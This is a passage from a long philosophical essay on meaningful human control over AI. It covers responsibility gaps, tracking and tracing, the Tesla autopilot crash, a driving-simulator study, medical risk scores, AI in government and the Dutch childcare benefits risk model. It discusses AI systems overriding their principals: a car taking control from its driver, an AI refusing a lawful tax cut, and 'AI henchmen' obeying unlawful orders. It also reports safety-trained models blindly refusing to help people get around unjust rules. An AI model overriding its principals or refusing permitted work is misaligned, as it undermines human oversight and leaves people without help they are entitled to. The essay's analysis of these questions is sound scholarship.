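Not everyone thinks such gaps are a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out in 2016 that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think it can treat autonomous machines the same way, provided that the risk of failure is as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that builders know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, whereas nobody has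 yet established this for systems whose behaviour is hard to foresee and depends on many parties.

A more radical view is that responsibility gaps do not exist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a gap as a situation in which blame is fitting for something that an artificial agent did, although no human can be blamed for it. They argue that this is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
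2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.

The argument works on their definition of a responsibility gap, but many people who worry about such gaps need not accept it. They may mean only that a system causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks agree that this can happen and call it an accident. They also acknowledge that other definitions are useful, so part of the dispute is about words. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

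Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people see responsibility gaps everywhere. People tend to assume that a terrible outcome must be somebody's fault, and they often overlook indirect blame. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's factory example, safety officers and facility managers fail to install crucial safety measures, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The machine's operators have an excuse, because the safety measures were not their job, but the officers and managers are indirectly to blame. Engineers whose negligence causes a self-driving car to crash are to blame in the same way. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such people "enablers", a group that also includes manufacturers and regulators.

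They also object to comparing machines with adult humans. Robert Sparrow, an early critic of autonomous weapons, argued that a person who did what such a weapon might do would immediately face a war crimes charge. But if machines cannot respond to moral reasons, a young child is a better comparison, and people do not see a gap in responsibility when a young child causes harm.

On this view, people should worry instead about a control gap, a concept Hindriks and Veluwenkamp introduced in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). A system has a control gap if it cannot respond to moral reasons, or at least behave as though it did, as well as it should. The test is whether it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. If people are likely to use a car in fog and it cannot handle fog, it has a control gap even on a sunny day, before it has hurt anyone. The enablers have a duty to close the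 gap, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp compare this duty to van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility. Enablers can give operators meaningful human control, add safety barriers, or restrict where the system may operate. In principle, they could also turn the machine into a genuine moral agent.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that this would make a machine acceptable once it made fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that the standard for machines may be higher, since people might forgive a flaw that is part of being human but not forgive it in a product. This answers the objection but does not settle who sets the standard, which is also a problem for the tracking thresholds.

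Other philosophers accept that harm can occur without fault but still want somebody to answer for it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes furthest and argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against is morally answerable for it, whether or not they were at fault. When an autonomous lorry kills someone, those answerable may include its software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users.

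Kiener would probably say that Herbert owes April an answer too, because he rejected her and had a duty to guard against discrimination. Herbert could answer with an acknowledgement or an apology, without explaining the algorithm. Kiener therefore uses "answerable" more broadly than Kozlovski does. His proposal gives victims somebody to turn to, but it does not show that anyone understood the system beforehand. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague reach a related conclusion about opaque AI in healthcare, but from the opposite premise. They think that the gaps are real and that those involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for.

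The tracing condition does not depend on whether responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that even without such gaps, designers still have to make sure that the right person has the kind of control that responsibility requires. Identifying control gaps is not enough to ensure this. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks attribute a control gap in an artificial agent to a failure by its enablers, but in the weapon example every enabler may have a decent excuse. The programmers could reasonably expect the army to train its commanders, and the army could reasonably expect the manufacturer to mention any serious limits. If they all share the duty to close the gap, each can leave it to the others. Before deploying the weapon, an army that applies the tracing condition has to find or train one person who knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility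 for its use.

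## What happened when the conditions were applied to cars and medicine?

In 2016 a Tesla Model S in autopilot mode hit a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The car's sensors had failed to recognise the lorry. Autopilot could steer and control the speed on a motorway, but the driver had to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had performed within its known limits and that the driver had not taken the wheel despite several warnings.

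Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the crash as a problem of tracing. The driver may have had too little training or experience to know how hard it is to supervise a car that mostly drives itself, and the name "autopilot" may have misled him. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019), Mecacci and Santoni de Sio asked whether the car had also failed to track his reasons. A driver has many reasons at once, and the car responded to some of them.

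### From steering right to getting home

Traffic engineers already had an account of control. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into three levels: strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring, and operational steering and braking. On this view, roughly, people control a car to the extent that it responds to them on any of these levels. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find this standard too low. Someone who only sets the destination would count as in control, even without understanding how the car gets there. The steering software would also count as a controller, although only humans can be responsible for a crash.

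Their alternative comes from the philosophy of action. A single movement usually has several correct explanations, nested inside one another. A car steers right because the driver intends to steer right, but also because she is leaving the motorway, going home, and hoping to be rested for work tomorrow. The scale of reasons orders such explanations by how closely they influence what the system does:

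| Position on the scale | Example | Who typically has this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most proximal | The intention to steer right | Driver |
| More distal | The plan to get home safely | Driver |
| Most distal | The duty to help accident victims | Government, society |

Distal reasons usually come earlier than proximal ones and are more complex, with proximal reasons as their parts. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a controller's intention to avoid a crater is still the most proximal reason for a Mars vehicle's turn, even if the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

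Michon's levels describe one driver's thinking. The scale also includes the people who write traffic laws and design roads, so several people can control the same car at once. A driverless car could be under human control through these lawmakers and road designers.

The Tesla responded well to proximal reasons, in that it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But it could not respond to his intention to arrive alive. It failed to detect the lorry and could not recognise that he was not going to intervene. If it had recognised this, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings. Detecting the lorry and responding to the driver's inaction would both involve more automation. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control, as long as it makes the system more responsive to the relevant reasons.

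They also sketch how a car might settle conflicts between reasons:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

In their story, Lucy distrusts her autopilot and drives herself home through dense fog. She does not see a wrecked car in her lane, but her own car swerves around it because driving straight on would conflict with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same place with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and instructs him to get out and help, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

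Unlike Lucy's car, which serves her own aim, John's enforces somebody else's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend John's car. They say that other rules could give drivers more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. The scale cannot settle that disagreement, because a reason's distance from the action does not determine its importance. Under rule 1, a law against crossing a solid line would stop a driver from swerving around a child, unless the designers had placed the protection of life further from the action than that law.

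### Four properties for designers

A scale of reasons gives engineers little guidance on what to build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to provide more by proposing four properties that a system should have. The group includes engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, including van den Hoven. They illustrate the properties with an automated car and a hiring system that scores applicants' video interviews.

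First, the system should have an explicit moral operational design domain and stay within it. Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car's automation is designed to work, such as certain roads and weather. Outside them, the human driver is responsible. The moral version also covers where people ought to use the system. A hammer can drive a nail or injure a person, but only driving the nail is morally acceptable. A hiring system may be able to score any interview, but its moral domain also depends on the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves.

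Writing down the domain in which a system may operate supports tracing, because it makes designers and users aware of what they are responsible for. Keeping the system inside that domain supports tracking. Engineers have proven methods for enforcing physical limits. Geofencing keeps a vehicle within a mapped area, and flight envelope protection blocks commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are much harder to enforce, because people disagree about them and cannot express many of them in numbers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundary will remain blurred, so they want humans to decide when a system may cross it and whether to use AI at all.

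Next, people and machines need compatible representations of the task, of who does what, and of each other's limits. If a driver believes the car is in charge while its software is designed to leave control to the driver, nobody is steering. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software may each represent "teamwork" differently. This property mainly supports tracking, since software cannot respond properly to a reason it represents wrongly.

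The third property concerns ability and authority, and it fits into one line:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. A driver whose alarm sounds a second before impact has full authority over the steering wheel but almost no ability to use it. A manager who approves every hiring recommendation without assessing the applicants is in a similar position. Matching responsibility to authority and ability plausibly serves both the tracking and tracing conditions, because a person who can correct the machine helps the whole system track reasons, and tracing an outcome to someone who could not have changed it only makes that person a scapegoat.

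Finally, there should be explicit links between what the system does and what people decided. The forward link requires people to be aware of their responsibility when they make decisions that will affect the system's behaviour. The backward link requires investigators to be able to find the human decisions behind an outcome readily, so organisations have to keep records of them. This serves tracing. A responsible engineer might exist without anyone being able to find her, so the condition may demand more than the 2018 account did, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge.

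In their view, a system that completely lacks any one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, and a system that has all four may still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and how much of each is enough remains an open question, as it did for the tracking thresholds.

### Calvert's framework

Calvert turns from the properties of a system to the people and organisations around it. His framework has three levels:

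- The machine and its user, sometimes with a remote supervisor.
- The designers, manufacturers and trainers, together with the surroundings in which the machine operates.
- Government, regulators and society.

Control also has to keep up with change. Users gain experience and some machines learn, which Calvert calls proximal updating. In distal updating, people further away make deliberate changes, such as issuing new software or retraining users.

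To apply the framework, an organisation maps all these parts, identifies who operates the machine directly and who influences it from a distance, and then works through tracing and tracking. In Calvert's healthcare example, the organisation would have to decide whether physicians, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for an AI diagnosis. Physicians would approve each diagnosis before treatment, and the system would alert them when its confidence was low. Calvert also adds redundancy, which the theory had not included, so that there are backups if one form of control fails.

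The framework is much stronger on tracing than on tracking. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is "more difficult to capture", because somebody has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. A hospital could complete the map and still not know whether its diagnostic software responds to the right facts.

### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcycle

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed using the four properties. The participants were 24 licensed drivers aged 23 to 36, most of them students or academics. Each wore a virtual reality headset and sat at a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car drove along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, and the driver could steer but not brake. Drivers repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic on a road with oncoming cars.

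After one manual drive, each person did eight drives with automation, four in each of two modes. In shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. In traded control, the automation gave up control completely once the driver pushed hard enough, and began to take over again after the driver had eased off for more than a second. At some point on every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit him unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers that the system could make such mistakes.

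They recorded how the drivers steered and how quickly they reacted. After each drive, the participants also rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". Of eight predicted differences in behaviour between the modes, the data supported four:

| Measure | Traded control, compared with shared control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations longer |
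| Strongest force on the wheel | 0.57 standard deviations higher |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 standard deviations lower |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 standard deviations fewer |

The modes did not differ clearly in how much the driver and the automation steered against each other, how often drivers reversed the wheel, how smooth the ride was, or how far the car strayed from its programmed path. Some of the difference in reaction times and takeovers may come from measurement, because the researchers had to detect driver interventions differently in each mode.

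People's feeling of control matched their measured control poorly. George and colleagues had predicted that five behavioural measures would be associated with a stronger feeling of control, but none was in the predicted direction. Contrary to the prediction, people felt more in control on drives when they reacted more slowly (a coefficient of 0.24, p = 0.014). Perhaps a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested 15 links between behaviour and ratings, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.003.

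Only one of the 15 predictions held up, and it would still be significant after that correction. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions (−0.34, p = 0.001). But the car followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver. People could therefore feel understood when the path happened to suit them, even though the car was not tracking their reasons.

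The results are more favourable when the modes are compared as a whole. Drivers reacted faster under shared control and reported having more control, although the researchers treat this comparison of ratings as exploratory. They consider the study a trial of their method rather than a general finding about drivers, because the participants were few and similar to one another, they had no pedals, and the automation was deliberately simple.

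Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes. Telling people that they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even where the design made it harder for them to act. For tracing, a driver's sincere acceptance of responsibility is therefore weak evidence that the driver can fulfil it. A questionnaire can help find confusing designs, but it cannot replace a test of what the system and the driver do.

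### A patient whom nobody believes

In medicine, machines are rarely in control. Surgical robots mostly reproduce the surgeon's movements, and Calvert notes that medical decision-support systems always have a clear human controller. Pozzi (2023), in *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?*, describes a case that casts doubt on how much having a human controller guarantees. Kathryn, a woman in acute pain, could not get medication because software had given her a high risk score for opioid misuse. She knew that she was not addicted and had never misused drugs, but her word did not count against the score. American doctors are supposed to treat such scores as the start of a conversation, but they cannot see how the software calculates them and may face legal action if the authorities consider them overprescribers.

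Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that meaningful human control over such systems requires epistemic justice. Patients are among the people whose reasons a medical system should track, since modern medicine expects them to decide together with their doctors. Epistemic injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, means wronging people as knowers, for example by disbelieving them out of prejudice. When this keeps patients' knowledge out of a decision, the system cannot track their reasons, because it can only respond to reasons that reach it.

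By the tests from the permit example, tracking fails here because changing only what Kathryn told her doctor would apparently not have changed the decision. A doctor who listened and could safely overrule the score would restore tracking for the clinic as a whole, whatever the software did, but the threat of legal action makes that less likely.

Clinicians can suffer the same injustice when a hospital trusts software over their judgement. Inviting patients to take part is not enough, because an institution can consult people and still give no weight to what they say. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio therefore look for remedies in how power is distributed, including who decides how hospitals develop and introduce AI.

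Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, replies that critics of medical AI too often presume epistemic injustice without demonstrating it. Epistemic injustice in Fricker's sense requires prejudice, but a doctor may side with the software out of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If a well-tested system is more accurate than the patient on some question, giving the patient's word less weight may be a proper response to the evidence. Refusing to use such a system could deprive other patients of good care. Hummel also denies that meaningful human control automatically excludes epistemic injustice, since other moral reasons might outweigh it in a particular case.

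Hummel is right that the charge of injustice needs evidence, but tracking can fail whether or not that charge is true. If a doctor ignores a patient's true and relevant account, the decision fails to respond to it, whether the cause is prejudice, automation bias or fear of prosecution. Doctors need not believe every patient, since some do misuse opioids and deny it, but tracking requires that a credible account could change the decision. A hospital can test this without first proving that anyone is prejudiced. A system's average accuracy does not show whether tracking succeeds in a given case, because the patient may know something that the software has no data on.

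### Why government is a harder case

The designers of a motorway autopilot can list the roads and weather it has to handle and exclude the rest. A licensing office can do much the same for café tables. But a government as a whole cannot exclude an epidemic or a bank failure from its operational domain.

People also agree far more about what a car is for. Drivers, manufacturers and regulators may argue about John, but they all want the car to arrive without hitting anyone. People agree less about the purpose of medicine, since relieving pain can conflict with preventing addiction. In housing or immigration policy, people often disagree about the purpose itself.

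Feedback is also slower for policy than for driving. In the simulator, each driver faced eight failures in about 14 minutes and could feel through the wheel when the automation's steering differed from their own. The effects of a housing policy may take a decade to appear. By then, interest rates and several other policies will have changed too, and no one can rerun the decade with only one fact changed.

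A driver also usually knows the destination before setting off. But in creative work with generative AI, Cao (2026) points out in *What Makes Creation Human?*, people's reasons may form, change or disappear as they work. The usual tracking condition fits such cases badly because it compares a system's behaviour with reasons people already have. Policymaking is often more like this than like driving. Ministers may discover what they want only by arguing over the options, and if an AI system drafted those options, it has already influenced the reasons it should track.

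## Whose reasons count, and what if they conflict?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system tracks be human and relevant in the circumstances. The system need not always follow its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently follows those of someone else along the chain, such as a designer, legislator or policymaker. They think nobody can settle in advance whose reasons it should track, because the answer depends on the system, the chain of command and the situation.

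### The unlawful attack

A commander knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but she uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and succeeds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon meets both conditions. The attack traces back to the commander, who understands the weapon and her own responsibility. The weapon also tracks human reasons, because it responds to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield that matter for her aims, even though it does not respond to some important moral reasons or to much of its surroundings.

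This result fits the purpose of the account, since the commander is clearly responsible. If the weapon's defects put it outside human control, she could use them as an excuse. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that meaningful human control offers no safeguard against "evil human controllers". Because the commander had control, anyone who condemns the attack has to appeal to law or morality.

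However, this result depends on whose reasons are treated as "relevant". The same paper argues that current autonomous weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires, such as judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. The commander's weapon cannot do this either, but it passes because the reasons that count are those of a commander who does not want to obey the law, rather than those of soldiers who do. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

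Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values a system should follow. They suggest, for example, that an automated car should always follow the written traffic rules, sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, and possibly not one driver's peculiar habits. This judgement is sensible, but it does not follow from the tracking condition. It is also fairly easy to make, because a public authority has already written most of the rules. When a system works for the public authority itself, its designers cannot rely on a higher authority to settle the question in the same way.

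### The reasons people have and the reasons they act on

To narrow down which reasons matter, Veluwenkamp starts by distinguishing normative from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on, which may be mistaken. For example, if Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet, that belief and desire are her motivating reason. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. Both kinds occur all along the scale of reasons, from steering right to doing well at work, so the scale does not determine which kind a system should track.

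Veluwenkamp's argument for normative reasons begins with a drug addict whose craving is irresistible. On theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, she lacks control. Yet she responds well to her motivating reasons, since she wants a high, believes the drug will give her one, and takes it. But she cannot act on her normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of stopping, such as the better life she would have. So the reasons to which these theories require an agent to respond must be normative ones. Meaningful human control derives much of its plausibility from these theories, and Veluwenkamp concludes that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons too.

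Other researchers had mostly assumed otherwise. In a 2018 paper that Veluwenkamp quotes, Calvert and colleagues used "reasons" to mean any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour, including intentions and plans. A car built on that definition would carry out a plan even if the plan was mistaken.

Veluwenkamp's reading seems to reverse the verdict on the commander. The lives of civilians are a reason against her attack whether or not she cares about them, and her weapon does not respond to that reason. Yet she is still to blame. Fischer and Ravizza can explain why, because they ask only whether a person's way of deciding can respond to good reasons, and a wicked person may have that capacity without using it. The tracking condition is stricter. A system that reliably did what normative reasons favour would hardly ever do wrong, so meaningful human control would come close to guaranteeing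 good conduct, which the 2018 paper denies. One way to avoid this is to ask whether the commander and the weapon together could have responded to the civilians' lives as a reason. They could have, because she was able to call off the attack out of concern for the civilians.

Kozlovski objects to the normative reading with a different case. A gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. Kozlovski thinks the decision is terrible but doubts that the car should refuse. He would accept a refusal if a passenger wanted to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. A defender of Veluwenkamp could reply that people's right to run their own lives is a normative reason, and a strong one when they choose where to go. That answers the objection, but somebody then has to decide how much this right weighs against the child's interests.

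### If everyone has the same reasons

Veluwenkamp also argues that the account conflicts with some well-known moral theories:

1. Meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in this.
3. If everyone has the same reasons, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
4. So meaningful human control is incompatible with theories on which everyone has the same reasons.

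The argument relies on a distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons, which goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If a man has a reason to visit a woman because she is his mother, that reason is agent-relative, since her neighbour does not share it. But if his reason is that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason to do so. Classical utilitarians, who want people to maximise happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

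Suppose the operator and the designer of an automated car have the same normative reasons. If the car responds perfectly to the operator's reasons, it responds equally well to the designer's. If it then injures someone, knowing that it tracked those reasons does not help to decide whether the operator or the designer is responsible. Motivating reasons do not cause this problem, since each person has their own beliefs and desires.

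Veluwenkamp sees three ways forward:

- Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. This is costly, because many philosophers and many other people accept theories that imply it.
- Track motivating reasons after all. This is compatible with every moral theory, but the account then loses the support of theories of responsibility.
- Give up the second premise. Tracking then requires only that a system follow the relevant normative reasons, whoever has them, and tracing alone determines who is responsible.

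He prefers the last option. It gives each condition a clear role, and the commander would be responsible through tracing alone. But meaningful human control would no longer be just the control that responsibility requires, because a system could fail the tracking condition, and so lack meaningful human control, while somebody is fully responsible for what it does.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a way to keep the second premise. They argue that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. In their example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her messages and meetings. The agent has a decent justification each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it turns away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice. As their supervisor, she has a reason to make time for them that a journalist, say, would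 not have, even if she never told the agent about it. If the agent tracks that reason, this helps to show that the responsibility is hers.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this solution has a narrower scope. It works only if somebody occupies a role and the system tracks the reasons that come with it. Public offices fit well because laws usually spell out their duties. But roles can conflict, as when a student urgently needs help on the day a funder expects a report. Baum and colleagues also accept that reasonable people in comparable positions may set different priorities for the same kind of agent.

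### When reasons do not single out one option

Even people who agree on whose reasons count may find that those reasons, fully weighed, do not single out one best option. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose irrevocably between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, yet for many people it would not decide the matter.

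Reasons can rule out many options even when they underdetermine the choice among those that remain. There is no unit for measuring the justice of an immigration policy, but a policy that rejects applicants because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair and unbiased quotas.

Kozlovski's main example for tracking is a mutiny. Soldiers rebel over unpaid wages, poor conditions or overlong service, and an officer has to respond. Historically, some officers have negotiated and others have punished harshly, even with executions. The right response depends on what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and the officer has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A decision-support system could assign a number to each factor and calculate which response scores highest. Kozlovski finds this absurd because there is no best answer for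 more information or computing power to reveal.

The notation used earlier for double tracking makes the problem precise. One of its conditionals, ¬R □→ ¬X, requires that if the reasons did not favour an action X, the system would not do X. If the reasons favour neither negotiation nor punishment over the other, this conditional rules out both. A system could not meet it and still choose between them, and neither could a human officer. A weaker requirement avoids this. Let E be the set of options that the reasons leave open:

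- If X were not in E, the system would not do X: X ∉ E □→ ¬X

This would still rule out executing soldiers over a minor protest, and people could still test it by changing the facts of a case. But it doesn't settle how the system chooses within E, where the choice has to depend on something other than the balance of reasons.

A language model's priorities may come from the company that trained it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) compares a model before and after its developer aligned it (trained it to behave as intended). Neither version was neutral, as the original prioritised shareholders and the aligned version prioritised customers and employees. An organisation that uses such a model adopts its priorities, and cannot know what they are without measuring them.

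Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for tracking do not solve the problem. Normative reasons are often the ones that fail to settle a choice, and a moral operational design domain excludes some reasons but may leave a tie among the rest. He also objects that the scale of reasons would need a numerical value for each reason, and so a unit of measurement that may not exist. This objection goes too far, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio only need to put reasons in order. Still, their rule would select one reason even when the reasons do not settle the choice.

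For tracing, Kozlovski imagines a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, although the reasons would support either choice. When the doctor asks why, the system cites A's age. That is a reason to choose A, but B also has good claims, and the answer does not explain why A's should prevail. In the terms of the hiring case, accountability may survive, because the explanation can still show that no clearly bad reason was involved. Answerability suffers because the doctor cannot justify the choice to B. Attributability suffers too, because she has little ground to contest a reasonable recommendation and may just accept it, and the decision then no longer expresses her values.

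The 2018 tracing condition is less demanding than this. A doctor could meet it if she accepts her responsibility and knows that the system sometimes breaks ties and how it does so. Underdetermination is therefore a greater problem for tracking than for tracing, although patient B still deserves an explanation.

### Returning the choice or fixing a procedure

Kozlovski mentions one possible reply, which is to build systems that detect underdetermined cases and return them to a person. The philosopher Ruth Chang's work suggests why a person should decide. She holds that in such cases people can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. Someone who commits to the clarinet gains a reason to be a musician that they did not have when they were weighing the options. A hospital's software probably could not create such a reason on the doctor's behalf.

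But the system first has to recognise these cases. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave leading models problems about people's preferences in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. Some of the problems had no determinate answer, because information was missing or no solution existed, and the models systematically failed to tell these apart from the problems that did. Moral reasons may differ from such preferences, but the result gives little reason to trust a model to flag its own hard cases.

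The way developers collect training data may contribute to this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people comparing two options generally have to prefer one and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. The data then show a preference where the person may have had none. According to *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), competing priorities within a single person can cause failures even before anyone combines the views of different people. Its analysis suggests that developers could partly remedy this by recording when people are undecided and letting the model learn from that.

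Returning choices to people also takes time. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that when values conflict and share no common measure, a system can only weight them implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily, or defer to people on each decision, which does not scale. The paper treats arbitrary tie-breaking as giving up on alignment with human values. That seems too harsh if the system chooses only among options that the reasons leave open, since none of them would be wrong. The greater danger is that a system that breaks every tie in the same way could favour the same kind of patient thousands of times, which a lottery would not do.

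People in a hospital or legislature could instead make the difficult choice once, in public, by fixing a procedure in advance. For example, they could let waiting time or a lottery decide between patients with equally strong medical claims. The system can then track the procedure, and the doctor can tell patient B what the rule is, who chose it and how it favoured A.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines who should make such choices. Reasonable people disagree about which reasons matter and how much, so nobody can simply show that a system follows the correct ones. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic approaches want to fill it with a political justification, namely that the people affected had a say.

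Defenders of voting sometimes argue that large groups are more likely to be right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But the theorem assumes that a correct answer exists. If reasons leave two options open, a majority cannot discover which one is best, and a vote has to be justified by its fairness or legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either experts or the public can decide alone, and suggest combining them. People can also disagree about the procedure, but if its rules are published, they can see them and change them.

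### The dilemma for public power

It matters most whose reasons a system tracks when those people govern. A government's AI that tracks what its rulers want may help them abuse their power, as the weapon served the commander. If it tracks what they should want, it may override them, even if they were elected and the AI is wrong about what they should want.

The first danger is greater with machines than with human staff. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Law-Following AI* about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for the people they serve, and argue that in government these may be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders. An article in Lawfare recalls a hypothetical case from US Supreme Court justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, in which a president orders a commando unit to assassinate a political rival. Whether or not the president is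 immune from prosecution, the soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of punishment gives them a motive to do so. An AI agent has no innate fear of punishment. By the reasoning of the unlawful-attack case, a government staffed by such agents could be under full human control, and that control would make it dangerous.

The second danger arises because somebody has to specify what rulers ought to want. If the designers do it, they gain authority over the government without being elected. They could justify this if they were certain to be right, but the justificatory gap means they cannot be. Voters may also have chosen a policy that the system judges bad. If the system refuses to carry out a lawful tax cut, it overrides an electorate, and not just one man's foolish decision, as a car does when it refuses to drive him to the casino.

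O'Keefe and colleagues propose a middle course, in which AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government are loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. This resembles the role-based approach, since the law defines what officials may ask for in that role. It reduces both the danger that the ruler's private wishes decide everything and the danger that the designers' moral views do, because publicly made rules set the limits.

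But laws can be unjust too, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change them. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that language models trained for safety routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rule is deeply unjust, absurd, or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Such a model would protect citizens from an official who breaks the law but not from a regime that writes oppressive laws. Giving it more freedom to judge which laws deserve obedience would bring back the danger that it overrides a legitimate government.

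The two dangers are only partly symmetrical, because a system can refuse an order without acting on a policy of its own. Civil servants are similarly expected to carry out lawful policies they dislike and refuse clearly unlawful orders. If an AI system refuses in error, officials can still take the matter to court or, if enough of them still know how, do the work themselves. Refusal is therefore the safer response when an order is clearly illegal, but this does not settle who should judge the unclear cases.

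## Can AI-run public administration meet the conditions?

Civil servants mostly apply rules to individual people and rarely have to refuse an unlawful order. They decide who gets a benefit, who owes money and whose file needs a closer look. Governments were automating these decisions long before language models existed, and two of their attempts became national scandals. In the Netherlands, officials used a model trained on old cases to help choose which families to check. In Australia, a department used a simple arithmetic formula to raise debts against people.

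### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of formal childcare. The tax administration's benefits department pays in advance, often before checking the claim, and recovers the money later if the claim is wrong. That makes the scheme easy to abuse. From 2011, political choices shifted the department's attention towards fraud, and this focus grew after a criminal gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

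The fullest official description of the software is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. From 2013 the department used a risk model to decide which applications its staff would check by hand:

1. The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
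2. The training produced a scorecard, which assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.
3. Each month, the model used the scorecard to give every new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. Officials checked, in principle, all applications that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.
5. The system approved the rest automatically.

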